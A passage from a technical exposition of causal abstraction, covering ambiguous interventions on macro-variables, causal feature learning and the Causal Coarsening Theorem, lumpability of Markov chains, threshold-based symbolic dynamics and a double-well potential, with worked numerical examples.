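This method averages the errors rather than the outcomes. If people put everything in X₁ half the time and everything in X₂ the other half, the average outcome is exactly 9, as the coarse model predicts, so comparing average outcomes would show no error. But the prediction is off by 1 for every intervention, so the average error is 1.

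The average error is valid only for the intervention distribution used to compute it. Replacing the heater with one that has no fan changes the probabilities of the versions of the intervention, so the old average no longer applies. The worst-case error still holds if the permitted interventions already included uneven ways of heating the room.

Errors can also enter through the detailed model. Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming that particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replacing the particles' energies with their average, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues show that the order of these steps affects the total error. If someone first abstracts exactly and then approximates the coarse model to within α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the error can be larger, because two microstates that are close together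 may map to macrostates that are far apart.

### Four repairs

There are four main ways to deal with a macro-variable whose versions have different effects. The table applies them to the linear example with a = 1 and b = 0.8.

| Repair | Linear example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the variable | Record X₁ and X₂ separately | More variables to measure and set |
| Reweight it | Use X₁ + 0.8X₂ | Other outcomes usually stay ambiguous |
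| Restrict the interventions | Always keep X₁ = X₂, so that Y = 0.9M | No prediction for other changes |
| Accept an error | Use Y = 0.9M for every version | Predictions up to 1 out when M is at most 10 |

A variable can be refined without going all the way back to the microstate. Chalupka and colleagues distinguish two microstates only if their effects differ. If that still leaves too many values, one can use a simpler variable that gives less control over the outcome. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) treat this as an optimisation problem, looking for the variable that retains the least information about the microstate while giving a chosen amount of control over the outcome.

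Reweighting is especially useful for quantities that change over time. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study a simple system with two equations:

Xₜ₊₁ := αXₜ + noise

Yₜ₊₁ := βXₜ + γYₜ + noise

For example, X might be a heater's output each hour and Y the temperature of a room, both measured as differences from their averages. The heater affects the room, the room doesn't affect the heater, and nothing else affects both. Even so, the observed relation between X and Y differs from the effect of setting X. Regressing the current temperature on the current output gives a slope of αβ/(1 − αγ), while holding the output one unit higher at all times raises the temperature by β/(1 − γ). With α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, these are about 0.67 and 2. They differ because the regression uses the output at a single moment, while the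 intervention changes it at every moment.

The right macro-variable is a weighted sum of past outputs:

S = β(Xₜ₋₁ + γXₜ₋₂ + γ²Xₜ₋₃ + …)

The temperature at time t equals S plus noise that is independent of the heater, so here observing S and setting it give the same prediction. With the same numbers, three changes would each raise S, and therefore the current temperature, by 2: running the heater one unit higher throughout, adding a burst of 2 units an hour ago, or adding a burst of 4 units two hours ago. As in the linear example, the weights are specific to one outcome. In a draughty room that retains no warmth from one hour to the next, the burst an hour ago would still raise the temperature by 2, but the burst two hours ago would have no effect.

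Janzing and colleagues also apply this method to rhythms. Over a long period, changing one frequency in X changes only the same frequency in Y, with an error that shrinks as the period gets longer. Setting the strength and timing of a rhythm therefore has an approximately well-defined effect in a linear system of this kind.

Restricting the permitted interventions leaves the variable unchanged but narrows the causal claim. Huang proves that, in linear systems, an intervention on an average is well defined if and only if the effects are the same along all the permitted directions of change. More than one way of changing the inputs can meet this condition. Suppose three inputs raise the outcome by 1, 2 and 3 per unit. Adding one unit of the middle input raises the outcome by 2, and so does adding half a unit of each of the others. Both changes add one unit to the total, so a policy-maker could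 permit both and the total would still have a well-defined effect.

This repair works well if the restriction reflects how people really act, as with the fan in the heater. It is risky if someone chooses the restriction to protect a conclusion. In the two-town example from *Phenomenological Causality*, one restriction makes average advertising the cause of average sales, and another makes average advertising the effect.

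### Abstractions that lose relevant information

Sometimes none of these repairs is available, for example when a researcher has only the coarse data or needs a very simple summary of an image. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, show how to build a consistent causal model in such cases. They treat an intervention on the macro-variable as a random choice among its versions and include the versions' probabilities in the model.

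In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, two insurance companies sell three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, but one leads to approval of a claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Giving a customer "a cheap plan" is therefore ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by assuming that each company goes on choosing between the cheap plans as it does now. At the first company, 80 per cent of the cheap plans sold are the one with the higher approval probability, so the probability of approval under a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the two plans in the opposite proportions, so its probability is 0.26.

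This solution changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company affects approval even among customers with cheap plans, because it affects which cheap plan they have. The coarse graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give general rules for adding such arrows. When the cells of a macro-variable mix microstates with different effects, the graph needs an arrow from each of the variable's direct causes to each of its direct effects, and hidden common causes need similar additions.

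They tested these rules on images of coloured handwritten digits, using only whether each image was light or dark to estimate its effect on a colour label. A neural network restricted to the ordinary graph failed to learn the right answer however much data it had. When the graph included the extra arrows, the network's error fell as the data increased and was lower than that of a network using the full images.

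The method gives the intervention a definite meaning, but the versions still differ. As with the two surgeons, the averages hold only under current arrangements, so a regulator who planned to ban the good cheap plan could not rely on the figure of 0.74.

Using observed frequencies also carries a risk. Tsao and colleagues consider the extreme case in which "setting" an aggregate only means selecting cases where it already has the desired value. Because this is only observation, a hidden common cause could make the aggregate look harmful, as the potassium deficiency did for bananas. It also can't be applied to a total that has never occurred, although causal models are often meant to predict the results of new situations. The probabilities of the versions can come from observation, but the intervention still has to break the link between the components and any hidden causes they share with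 the outcome.

### Which actions count as interventions

The commuting square compares interventions in two models. Testing a model against the world also requires deciding which real actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a natural way of deciding this makes causal models impossible to refute.

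They illustrate the problem with an imaginary conversation. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A as it was. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A is now fixed at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until B is 5 and A behaves as before, and she takes this as confirmation. But someone who believed that B causes A could dismiss this last experiment by saying that Omar had also intervened on A. If an action counts as an intervention only when it has the predicted result, every model that fits the observational data will pass every experiment.

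This circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable requirements for matching actions with interventions:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
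- An action that creates dependencies that the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention at all.

They prove that, for any action that changes the variables' distribution, only the circular rule meets all four requirements. A researcher who wants a testable model therefore has to give up at least one requirement.

The same problem can arise with any claim that a macro-variable has a well-defined effect. When two versions of an intervention have different effects, a defender of the variable can say that one of them wasn't really an intervention on it. By discarding enough versions, the defender can make any variable's effect look unambiguous. A restriction on the permitted interventions is testable only if it is stated before anyone sees the results, in terms that do not refer to the outcome.

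One solution Jørgensen and colleagues propose is to give up the first requirement and count only perfect interventions, which set a variable regardless of its usual causes. This rule makes it possible to refute the claim that total cholesterol causes heart disease. Suppose somebody fixes everyone's LDL at the same level. Total cholesterol then varies only with HDL, so people with a higher total have less heart disease. Under this rule, the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, and the model wrongly predicts that the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease will stay the same. A defender can no longer save the model by saying that the action also interfered with heart disease. The disadvantage is that actions sometimes do interfere with both. If a drug changed total cholesterol and also affected the heart directly, the rule could lead researchers to reject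 a model that was correct about cholesterol.

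## Causal feature learning: building variables from their effects

Causal feature learning starts from an outcome and groups microstates by their effects on it, whereas the repairs described so far start from a variable that somebody has already proposed. Chalupka and colleagues first developed the method for images, where single pixels mean little and researchers may not know in advance which patterns matter. To find out what makes a neuron fire, a neuroscientist usually compares its responses to pictures that represent a few hypotheses, such as whole faces or parts of faces. If all the hypotheses are wrong, the experiment may not reveal what the neuron responds to.

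### Causal classes

Let I be an image and T an outcome that follows it, such as whether a neuron fires. Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for the operation that changes the pixels to image i and directly changes nothing else. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

The causal classes are the cells of the causal partition, and the macro-variable C records which class an image belongs to. An experimenter can carry out do(C = c) by showing any image in class c, since all of them give T the same probability. C is as coarse as it can be without mixing images that have different effects on T. Splitting a class would add a distinction that makes no difference to T.

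This guarantee holds only for the chosen outcome, so a second neuron needs its own partition. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, therefore rejects the idea that the world has one true set of macro-variables. Human vision tracks faces and objects, but an insect might do better tracking brightness, edges and motion.

### Horizontal and vertical bars

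The earlier example of artificial images with bars shows how causal classes differ from classes based on prediction. Suppose a tree is near the viewer half the time, and when it is, the image contains a vertical bar. A second factor, independent of the tree, puts a horizontal bar in half of the images. A neuron responds to the horizontal bar and also, by some route that bypasses the image, to the tree. It fires with probability 0 when neither is present, 1/3 with only the tree, 2/3 with only the horizontal bar, and 1 with both.

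An observer who sees a vertical bar can infer that there is a tree. An experimenter who draws a vertical bar doesn't plant one, so the tree is still there half the time. When the experimenter shows an image with a horizontal bar, the probability of firing is therefore

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83

whether or not the image also has a vertical bar. For an image without a horizontal bar, it is

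½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.17

| Image | Firing when observed | Firing when an experimenter shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

In general, with h standing for a state of the hidden factors, the two probabilities are

P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h)

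where each sum runs over all h. Observation weights the hidden states by how likely they are given the image, and manipulation weights them by how common they are overall.

The observational partition puts two images in the same cell if P(T | I = i) is the same for both. Here it has four cells, called observational classes, and the causal partition has two. Each causal class consists of two complete observational classes, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one.

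Chalupka and colleagues define a second macro-variable, the spurious correlate, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. In this example, it records whether the image contains a vertical bar. Together with C, it retains all the information in the image that helps predict the neuron's firing.

C itself can still be confounded. Suppose every image is either all black or all white, and a hidden factor influences both the colour and the outcome. If black and white have different effects, C is the colour. Its effect is well defined, but the probability of the outcome among observed black images generally differs from its probability when somebody shows a black image.

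### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Applying the definition of a causal class directly would require an experiment for every image, and there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even ten by ten pixels. Observational data are usually easier to collect, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem gives conditions under which they can replace most of the experiments.

The theorem concerns three discrete variables: an image I, an outcome T and a hidden variable H that may influence both. The outcome comes after the image and doesn't influence it. The theorem also uses a third partition, the confounding partition, which puts images i and j in the same cell if P(i | h) = P(j | h) for every hidden state h. Chalupka's 2017 version covers all joint distributions of T, H and I that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition. Among these, the distributions whose causal partition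 is not a coarsening of the observational partition form a set of measure zero. A line has measure zero in a plane, for example, so a point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of lying on it.

In other words, if two images have different effects, they almost always differ in what they predict as well. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix P(I | H) and P(T | I, H), so that only the probabilities of the hidden states can vary. This fixes the confounding partition and, apart from a set of measure zero, the causal partition.
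2. Take two images with different effects and suppose that they predict the outcome equally. After some algebra, this becomes a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the hidden states. The equation doesn't always hold. If it happens to hold when all hidden states are equally likely, making one slightly more likely and another slightly less likely can break it. A polynomial equation that fails somewhere holds only on a set of measure zero.
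3. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Integrating over all the permitted choices of P(I | H) and P(T | I, H) extends the result to the whole set of distributions.

Suppose, as an invented example of an exception, that a hidden factor is on half the time. Image A is three times as likely to appear when the factor is on as when it is off, and image B is three times as likely to appear when it is off. With image A, the outcome has probability 0.6 if the factor is on and 0.2 if it is off. With image B, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. The outcome then has probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 when an observer sees A, and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 when an observer sees B. But showing an image does not change the factor, so showing A produces the outcome with probability 0.4 and showing B produces it with probability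 0.6. The two images are therefore in the same observational class but have different effects.

If the factor were on 60 per cent of the time instead, the effects would be 0.44 and 0.64, and the observed probabilities would differ slightly, at 0.527 and 0.533. A researcher would need tens of thousands of observations of each image to detect the difference between those probabilities. Exact exceptions are negligible in the theorem's sense, but near-exceptions are not, and the two look the same in a finite dataset.

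The first published version of the theorem held the observational partition fixed instead of the causal and confounding ones. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding an error in an earlier version. The difficulty is that two images can predict the outcome equally for two reasons. All their underlying probabilities may match, which requires several equalities, or unequal probabilities may balance, as for A and B, which requires only one equality. Balancing is therefore the typical case among distributions in which two images predict the outcome equally. The corrected theorem assumes that images in the same observational class share their underlying probabilities, which excludes coincidental balances.

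This assumption needs a defence, because by the usual measure it is also infinitely unlikely that two images share their underlying probabilities. Chalupka answers that if nature contains causal macro-variables, such equalities have a reason, much as in the earlier discussion of faithfulness. The theorem therefore cannot establish that a system has useful macro-variables. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that the result matters only to someone who accepts this measure as a guide to which distributions occur. The measure is a doubtful guide for systems with feedback or design, such as a thermostat, where a mechanism can keep influences in balance.

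### From observations to a few experiments

The learning algorithm applies the theorem in four steps:

1. Use observational data to estimate P(T | I = i) for each image, and group the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class and measure its effect in an experiment. For a neuron, this could mean showing the image many times and counting how often the neuron fires.
3. Assign the measured effect to every image in the class. Observational classes with the same effect form one causal class.
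4. Train a neural network on these labels, so that it can predict the effects of new images.

In the example with the bars, four experiments are enough, however many images there are. But if nearly every image has its own observed probability, there are nearly as many observational classes as images, and the procedure needs nearly as many experiments. It also gives wrong answers in cases like that of A and B, where it would assign the effect measured for A to B as well. Testing a second image from each class would help catch such errors, with only one more experiment per class.

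C can be tested even though it is defined by its effects, because the trained network assigns a class to a new image before anyone has measured that image's effect. Chalupka and colleagues use the network to build a manipulator, which looks for the smallest change that would move an image into a different causal class. In each round, the manipulator alters a batch of images, the experimenter measures their true effects, and the network trains again with the results included. Chalupka and colleagues suggest that this can be seen as an attempt to train a classifier that resists adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it.

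Chalupka and colleagues tested the procedure on images with at most one bar in each direction and random noise in about 3 per cent of the pixels. The manipulator failed almost 40 per cent of the time after training on the observational data with causal labels, but only about 6 per cent of the time after 20 rounds. By then it changed the neuron's behaviour by adding or removing horizontal bars and left the vertical ones alone.

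In a second experiment, Chalupka and colleagues used handwritten digits, and the outcome was whether people recognised a particular digit. They trained a separate network for each of the ten digits. Each network altered 1,000 images, either to turn another digit into its own or to make its own digit unrecognisable. In every round, 200 online workers labelled 250 images each, so five people judged every image, and the majority label was used. The manipulations succeeded more often as the rounds went on, but they also became larger, since turning a 9 into a 0 that people accept, for example, requires redrawing whole strokes.

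### When the effect is also unknown

The method so far requires someone to choose the outcome, such as whether one neuron fires. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues extend it to cases where both the cause and the effect are detailed measurements, such as an image and the activity of many neurons. Two images are equivalent if each possible neural recording has the same probability after one image as after the other. Two neural recordings are equivalent if they are equally likely after every possible image.

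They tested the extension on a simulation of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons produce a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The other 50 neurons ignored the images and fell into a rhythm of their own half the time. The true causal structure was as follows:

| Image | Neither response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
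|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The simulation used 10,000 images, 2,500 of each type, and generated one recording per image. Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the order of the neurons so that their positions in the recordings did not reveal which neurons belonged together. The algorithm first estimated how likely each recording was after each image, which gave a large table with a row for each image and a column for each recording. It then grouped similar rows and similar columns, deliberately making more groups than necessary. Next, it counted how often each group of recordings followed each group of images. This gave a much smaller and less noisy table, in which the algorithm could merge groups with similar probabilities. Finally, a classifier assigned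 new images and recordings to the groups.

The algorithm found four classes of images and four of recordings, with probabilities very close to the true ones. It also ignored the rhythm in the other 50 neurons, which is conspicuous but isn't affected by the images. Grouping the recordings by appearance alone would have split each true class in two because of that rhythm. However, the test was easy. The dataset contained equal numbers of exactly the four relevant types of image, which Chalupka and colleagues could arrange only because they knew the answer.

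The definition of equivalent recordings is also stricter than it may seem. It separates two recordings if one is twice as likely as the other after every image, even though both carry the same information about which image was shown. An irrelevant rhythm present in 70 per cent of recordings could therefore split a class.

### Coarser variables within the same system

A neuroscientist may care only about the pulse. Chalupka and colleagues call a coarser pair of variables a subsidiary cause and effect if all the causal classes grouped under one value of the coarser cause give the coarser effect the same probabilities, and different values of the coarser cause give it different probabilities.

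The presence of a horizontal bar is a subsidiary cause of the pulse, because the pulse has probability 0.8 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of whether there is a vertical bar. The presence of a vertical bar is not a subsidiary cause of the pulse. Adding a vertical bar without specifying the rest of the image is an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the pulse, whose probability could be 0.8 or 0 depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. Adding a vertical bar does have a well-defined effect on the rhythm.

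An algorithm finds all such pairs by trying every way of merging the effect classes and working out which causes then become equivalent. This is quick for four effect classes, which have 15 partitions, but ten classes have 115,975.

Almost all possible systems have no subsidiary causes, so finding them is evidence of separate mechanisms. The evidence is stronger if the mechanisms also don't interact, as in the simulation, where two bars produce both responses with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

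### Winds and sea temperatures

El Niño is a climate pattern in which part of the equatorial Pacific becomes unusually warm, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) tested whether the method could find the two patterns without information about when they had occurred. The data were 13,140 pairs of 9 × 55-point maps of the region. One map in each pair showed east-west winds averaged over a week, and the other showed sea surface temperatures.

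The analysis predicted an average temperature map from each wind map, because estimating the probability of every temperature map after every wind map would have been difficult with so many points. It grouped winds with similar predictions, then grouped temperature maps by how closely they resembled the maps that occurred with each group of winds. With four wind groups and four temperature groups, one temperature group matched El Niño and another La Niña. Westerly winds along the equator occurred with El Niño and easterly winds with La Niña, as climate scientists would expect.

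This result supports using the method to find candidate causal classes, but it doesn't establish that the classes are causal. The data were observational, and nobody can set the winds over the Pacific to test one pattern from each group. Winds and sea temperatures also influence each other, whereas the theorem requires that the outcome not influence the cause. Finally, two wind patterns can lead to the same average temperatures with very different variation around them, so predicted averages are an imperfect guide.

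A later method, in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, looks for information bottlenecks between microstates, which are variables that compress one microstate while keeping what is relevant to another. In climate data, it found two variables that correspond to two known variations of El Niño.

### Continuous outcomes and the cost of binning

The theorem assumes discrete variables, but many outcomes, such as income, are continuous or nearly so. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend it to these outcomes by dividing the outcome into intervals. Two microstates are then equivalent if they give each interval the same probability. The extension is modest because the proof still treats the cause and the hidden variable as discrete.

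Binning also weakens the guarantee that members of a causal class have the same effect. If one training programme always raises annual income by $1,100 and another always raises it by $1,900, a bin from $1,000 to $2,000 puts them in the same class. The effect of the class is therefore well defined only to within the width of the bin.

Huang and colleagues examined what is lost by binning, using data from a randomised trial of job training in the United States. They grouped participants by training, age and education according to the change in their income. When they formed four groups without binning, one contained only people who had received no training. With ten bins, at least 32 per cent of the people in every group had received training. Binning hardly changed the division into two groups.

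Huang and colleagues then tried larger numbers of bins, up to 435. The untrained group reappeared in only two of the 13 settings, with 218 and 435 bins. With 262 bins, the lowest share of trained people in any group was 31 per cent, almost the same as with ten. They conclude that more bins make the group more likely to reappear, but two successes are weak evidence for a trend. The algorithm is also partly random, and they report only one figure for each number of bins. It would take repeated runs with and without bins to tell how much of the change comes from binning and how much from the instability of the grouping.

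The groups in this study are not causal classes in the original sense either, because the trial randomised the training but not the participants' ages or education. The grouping can show that training works differently for different people. A regression on the same data supports this. Training had no clear effect on participants of average age or below, but the estimated gain for older participants was about $2,900 larger.

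### Exact equality

Finite data cannot establish that two microstates have exactly the same effect, so every version of the algorithm groups microstates whose estimated effects are similar. The user or the clustering method determines how similar they must be.

Huang and colleagues prove that there are approximate partitions in which any sufficiently large part of a cell has nearly the same average probabilities as the whole cell. This is much weaker than the original condition because it doesn't constrain individual microstates. An intervention that always produced one unusual microstate could have a very different effect from interventions that produced others in the same cell. The result also concerns observed probabilities, so confounding can still make the averages differ from the effects of interventions.

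### Coarseness and the user's purposes

Kinney and Watson argue that probabilities alone can't determine the right degree of coarseness. They give an invented table of how smoking affects the age at which people die:

| | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

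Causal feature learning keeps Marlboro separate from other brands, although the difference is trivial for most purposes. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, because the two are equally likely in every row.

The second complaint is weaker than it looks. Whatever a person smokes, the two merged outcomes are as likely as each other, so halving the probability of the merged class gives the probability of each. The merger therefore loses no information for someone choosing among these three options. It would become harmful if a new option, such as a drug that prevented early deaths, made one outcome more likely than the other.

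In Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, the user also supplies a utility for each combination of cause and outcome. Two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same utility whatever the cause. Two causes are equivalent if both have the highest expected utility, or if neither does. In their example, the expected utility is about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro, 1,729 for smoking another brand and 1,947 for not smoking. The two kinds of smoking merge because neither has the highest expected utility, while early and late deaths stay separate because their utilities differ.

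Kinney and Watson's outcome classes depend entirely on the user's utilities and would be the same whatever the data contained. For outcomes, then, it is fair to object that the method only repeats what the user already cares about. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. For causes, a better reply is that the utilities alone don't determine which causes lead to good outcomes. When Kinney and Watson reanalysed the Pacific data, they used a utility that depended only on how close the sea temperature was to 26°C. The algorithm still needed the data to identify which winds mattered, and it picked out an extreme version of the westerly pattern associated with El Niño.

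A more serious problem is that pragmatic classes need not have well-defined effects. The causal variable can only distinguish the best options from the rest. If the table included a lethal poison, the poison would be in the same class as the two kinds of smoking, and setting the variable to that value could lead to almost any lifespan. The variable would also be useless to someone who couldn't stop smoking and had to choose among the remaining options.

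Purposes can enter through the choice of outcome and tolerance, which avoids this problem. Suppose the user keeps the four age bands and ignores differences of up to 0.005 in any probability. The two kinds of smoking then merge, not smoking stays separate, and each class has a well-defined effect on the age of death within that tolerance. But the partition may no longer be unique. If three brands give probabilities of 0.020, 0.024 and 0.028 for death before 50, the middle brand can share a class with either of the others, but all three cannot share one. This ambiguity cannot arise when effects must be exactly equal, because two effects that both equal a third also equal each other.

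## How continuous dynamics produces usable discrete states

Causal feature learning groups microstates into cells by their effect on a chosen outcome. In a system that changes over time, one useful outcome is the macro-variable's own next value. If every microstate in a cell leads to the same probabilities for the next macrostate, the macro-variable can serve as a state, and anyone who sets it can predict its future without knowing the microstate. But most physical quantities vary continuously, and dividing their range into a few cells usually groups together microstates that soon diverge.

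### Strong and weak lumpability

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose a chain has three states, a, b and c, and a modeller merges a and b. If a and b have the same probability of moving to c, the merged state has that probability too, whichever of the two the system is in.

In general, a chain is strongly lumpable with respect to a partition if all microstates in a cell have the same probabilities of moving to each cell. For any two microstates i and j in the same cell, and for every cell B,

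P(next state in B | i) = P(next state in B | j)

This is the condition for a well-defined effect, with the next macrostate as the outcome. Since the condition applies again at every later step, it covers all of the macro-variable's future states.

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and q is 0.4. The number on the left falls by one with probability 30/40 × 0.4 = 0.3, rises by one with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. There are about 850 million ways to choose which 30 molecules are on the left, and all of them give these probabilities. Setting the number to 30 therefore has a well-defined effect on the number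 on the left at later steps, but not on where a particular molecule will be.

Weak lumpability requires only that the merged process be a Markov chain for at least one distribution of starting microstates. Microstates in the same cell can then have different probabilities of moving to other cells, as long as they occur in suitable proportions. This is enough to predict an undisturbed system with those proportions, but an intervention can change them, and then the predictions may fail.

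### A deterministic rule that looks like a coin

The doubling map shows how much prediction and intervention can differ. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1), so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. The macro-variable is a symbol, 0 if x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that crosses the point. The present symbol is the first binary digit of x, the next symbol is the second digit, and so on. If the initial x is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, its binary digits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbols therefore have the same statistics as fair coin tosses, and no record of past symbols, however long, helps predict the next one.

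Suppose an experimenter sets the symbol to 0. Setting x to 0.1 does this, and the next value is 0.2, so the next symbol is 0. Setting x to 0.4 also does it, but the next value is 0.8, so the next symbol is 1. The manipulation is ambiguous, and the next symbol depends entirely on which value of x the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter instead chooses x at random from the lower half, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the experimenter would find that setting the symbol has no effect on the next one.

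Rosas and colleagues give a four-state chain that behaves like the doubling map with its range cut into quarters. From the first or third quarter, x moves to the lower half, and from the second or fourth it moves to the upper half. The two halves are weakly lumpable because the two quarters within each half are equally likely under the uniform distribution, but they aren't strongly lumpable because those two quarters lead to different halves.

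Using smaller cells only postpones the problem. Dividing the range into 1,024 equal cells fixes the first ten binary digits, so setting the cell determines the present symbol and the next nine, but not the one after that. No finite division into two or more intervals can work. If the next cell always depended only on the present cell, two points that started in the same cell would share a cell forever. But the map doubles the length of any small interval at each step until the interval covers the whole range, so some points that start in the same cell later fall in different cells.

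A partition with a single cell satisfies the condition, since its next value is always the same. Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that collapsing all microstates into one macrostate trivially makes two levels consistent. Useful discrete states must therefore meet the condition and still distinguish things that matter.

### Misplaced thresholds

Researchers often turn continuous experimental measurements into symbols by choosing a threshold more or less arbitrarily, for example by recording whether the temperature in a turbulent fluid is above or below some value. *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series* (Bollt, Stanford and colleagues, 2000) studies what happens when the threshold is in the wrong place. Its main example is the tent map, which doubles x if x is at most 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with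 2(1 − x).

With a threshold of 1/2, every sequence of symbols is possible, and an infinite sequence identifies the starting point. Other thresholds make some sequences impossible. The pattern low, high, high, high, low can occur when the threshold is 0.375, for example as 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24. No starting point produces it when the threshold is 0.3125, but it becomes possible again at 0.25, for example as 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08.

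Because patterns can disappear and return, moving the threshold further from 1/2 doesn't steadily reduce the variety of sequences. Bollt and colleagues measured this variety by the topological entropy, the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows with their length. It was highest at 1/2 and zero at the ends of the range, but it rose and fell many times in between. They found similar behaviour in a two-dimensional map and in measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. If two systems differ in complexity by this measure, the difference may therefore come from where the thresholds were placed.

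The threshold also changes how much of the past seems to matter. Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems*, calculated how many past symbols of the tent map help to predict the next one. They found none with the threshold at 0.5, as for the doubling map, but three at 0.444, four at 0.47 and five at 0.516. These are numerical estimates that count very small contributions as zero, but it is easy to check by hand that the past can matter when the threshold is not at 0.5. At 0.444, the next value is high half the time after a low value and about 60 per cent of the time after a high one.

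Adding a threshold at an arbitrary point can lengthen the memory, shorten it or leave it unchanged. But Cafaro and colleagues prove that one refinement, which splits each cell according to which cell comes next, shortens the memory by one symbol each time it is applied, until the memory is one symbol long.

Cafaro and colleagues measure causation by how much past symbols improve a prediction. Which symbols improve it depends on the threshold, so they conclude that causality depends on the observer. Their results support a narrower conclusion about prediction. Whatever the threshold, an experimenter who could set x would find that its present value determines the next one.

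### Two wells and a barrier

Adding noise to the doubling map helps if the cells are small. If each step adds a random amount of about 0.01, two values of x much closer together than that have nearly the same future, so a partition into several hundred cells comes close to strong lumpability. With only two cells, 0.1 and 0.4 are in the same cell but still lead to different symbols. For a few large cells to work, the dynamics must bring the microstates in each cell closer together.

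A particle in a double well meets this requirement most of the time. Suppose its potential energy at position x is

V(x) = (x² − 1)²

This curve has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, and a barrier of height 1 between them at x = 0. The particle moves through a thick fluid that slows it and also jostles it at random. With unit friction, negligible inertia and an inverse temperature of 10, its motion follows the equation

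dx = −4x(x² − 1) dt + √0.2 dW

The first term is the downhill force, and dW stands for the random kicks. The macro-variable is "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative.

Near the bottom of the right-hand well, the force is about −8(x − 1), so a displacement shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/8 = 0.125 units of time. After one unit, it makes almost no difference whether the particle started at 0.8 or 1.3. Crossing the barrier takes far longer, because it requires a rare run of kicks in the same direction. A standard approximation, Kramers' formula, gives the average time to cross as

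2π/√(8 × 4) × e¹⁰ ≈ 24,500

where 8 and 4 are the curvatures of the potential at the bottom of the well and the top of the barrier, and 10 is the height of the barrier times the inverse temperature. The particle thus forgets its exact position nearly 200,000 times faster than it changes wells. If an observer checks it every 10 units of time, it has a chance of about 1 in 2,400 of having changed sides since the last check, and its earlier history hardly affects that chance.

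Without noise, a particle that started on the right would stay there forever, so "right" would have an exact but uninteresting effect. Noise lets the particle change sides and, inside a well, erases the details that would otherwise influence when it does. Too much noise ruins the separation of timescales. Doubling the temperature cuts the crossing time to about 165.

Setting the particle to "right" still has ambiguous versions, because somebody could place it near the top of the barrier. The committor measures how ambiguous a position is. It is the probability q(x) that a particle released at x reaches the bottom of the right-hand well before the bottom of the left-hand one. For this system,

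q(x) = ∫ e^(10V(y)) dy from −1 to x, divided by the same integral from −1 to 1

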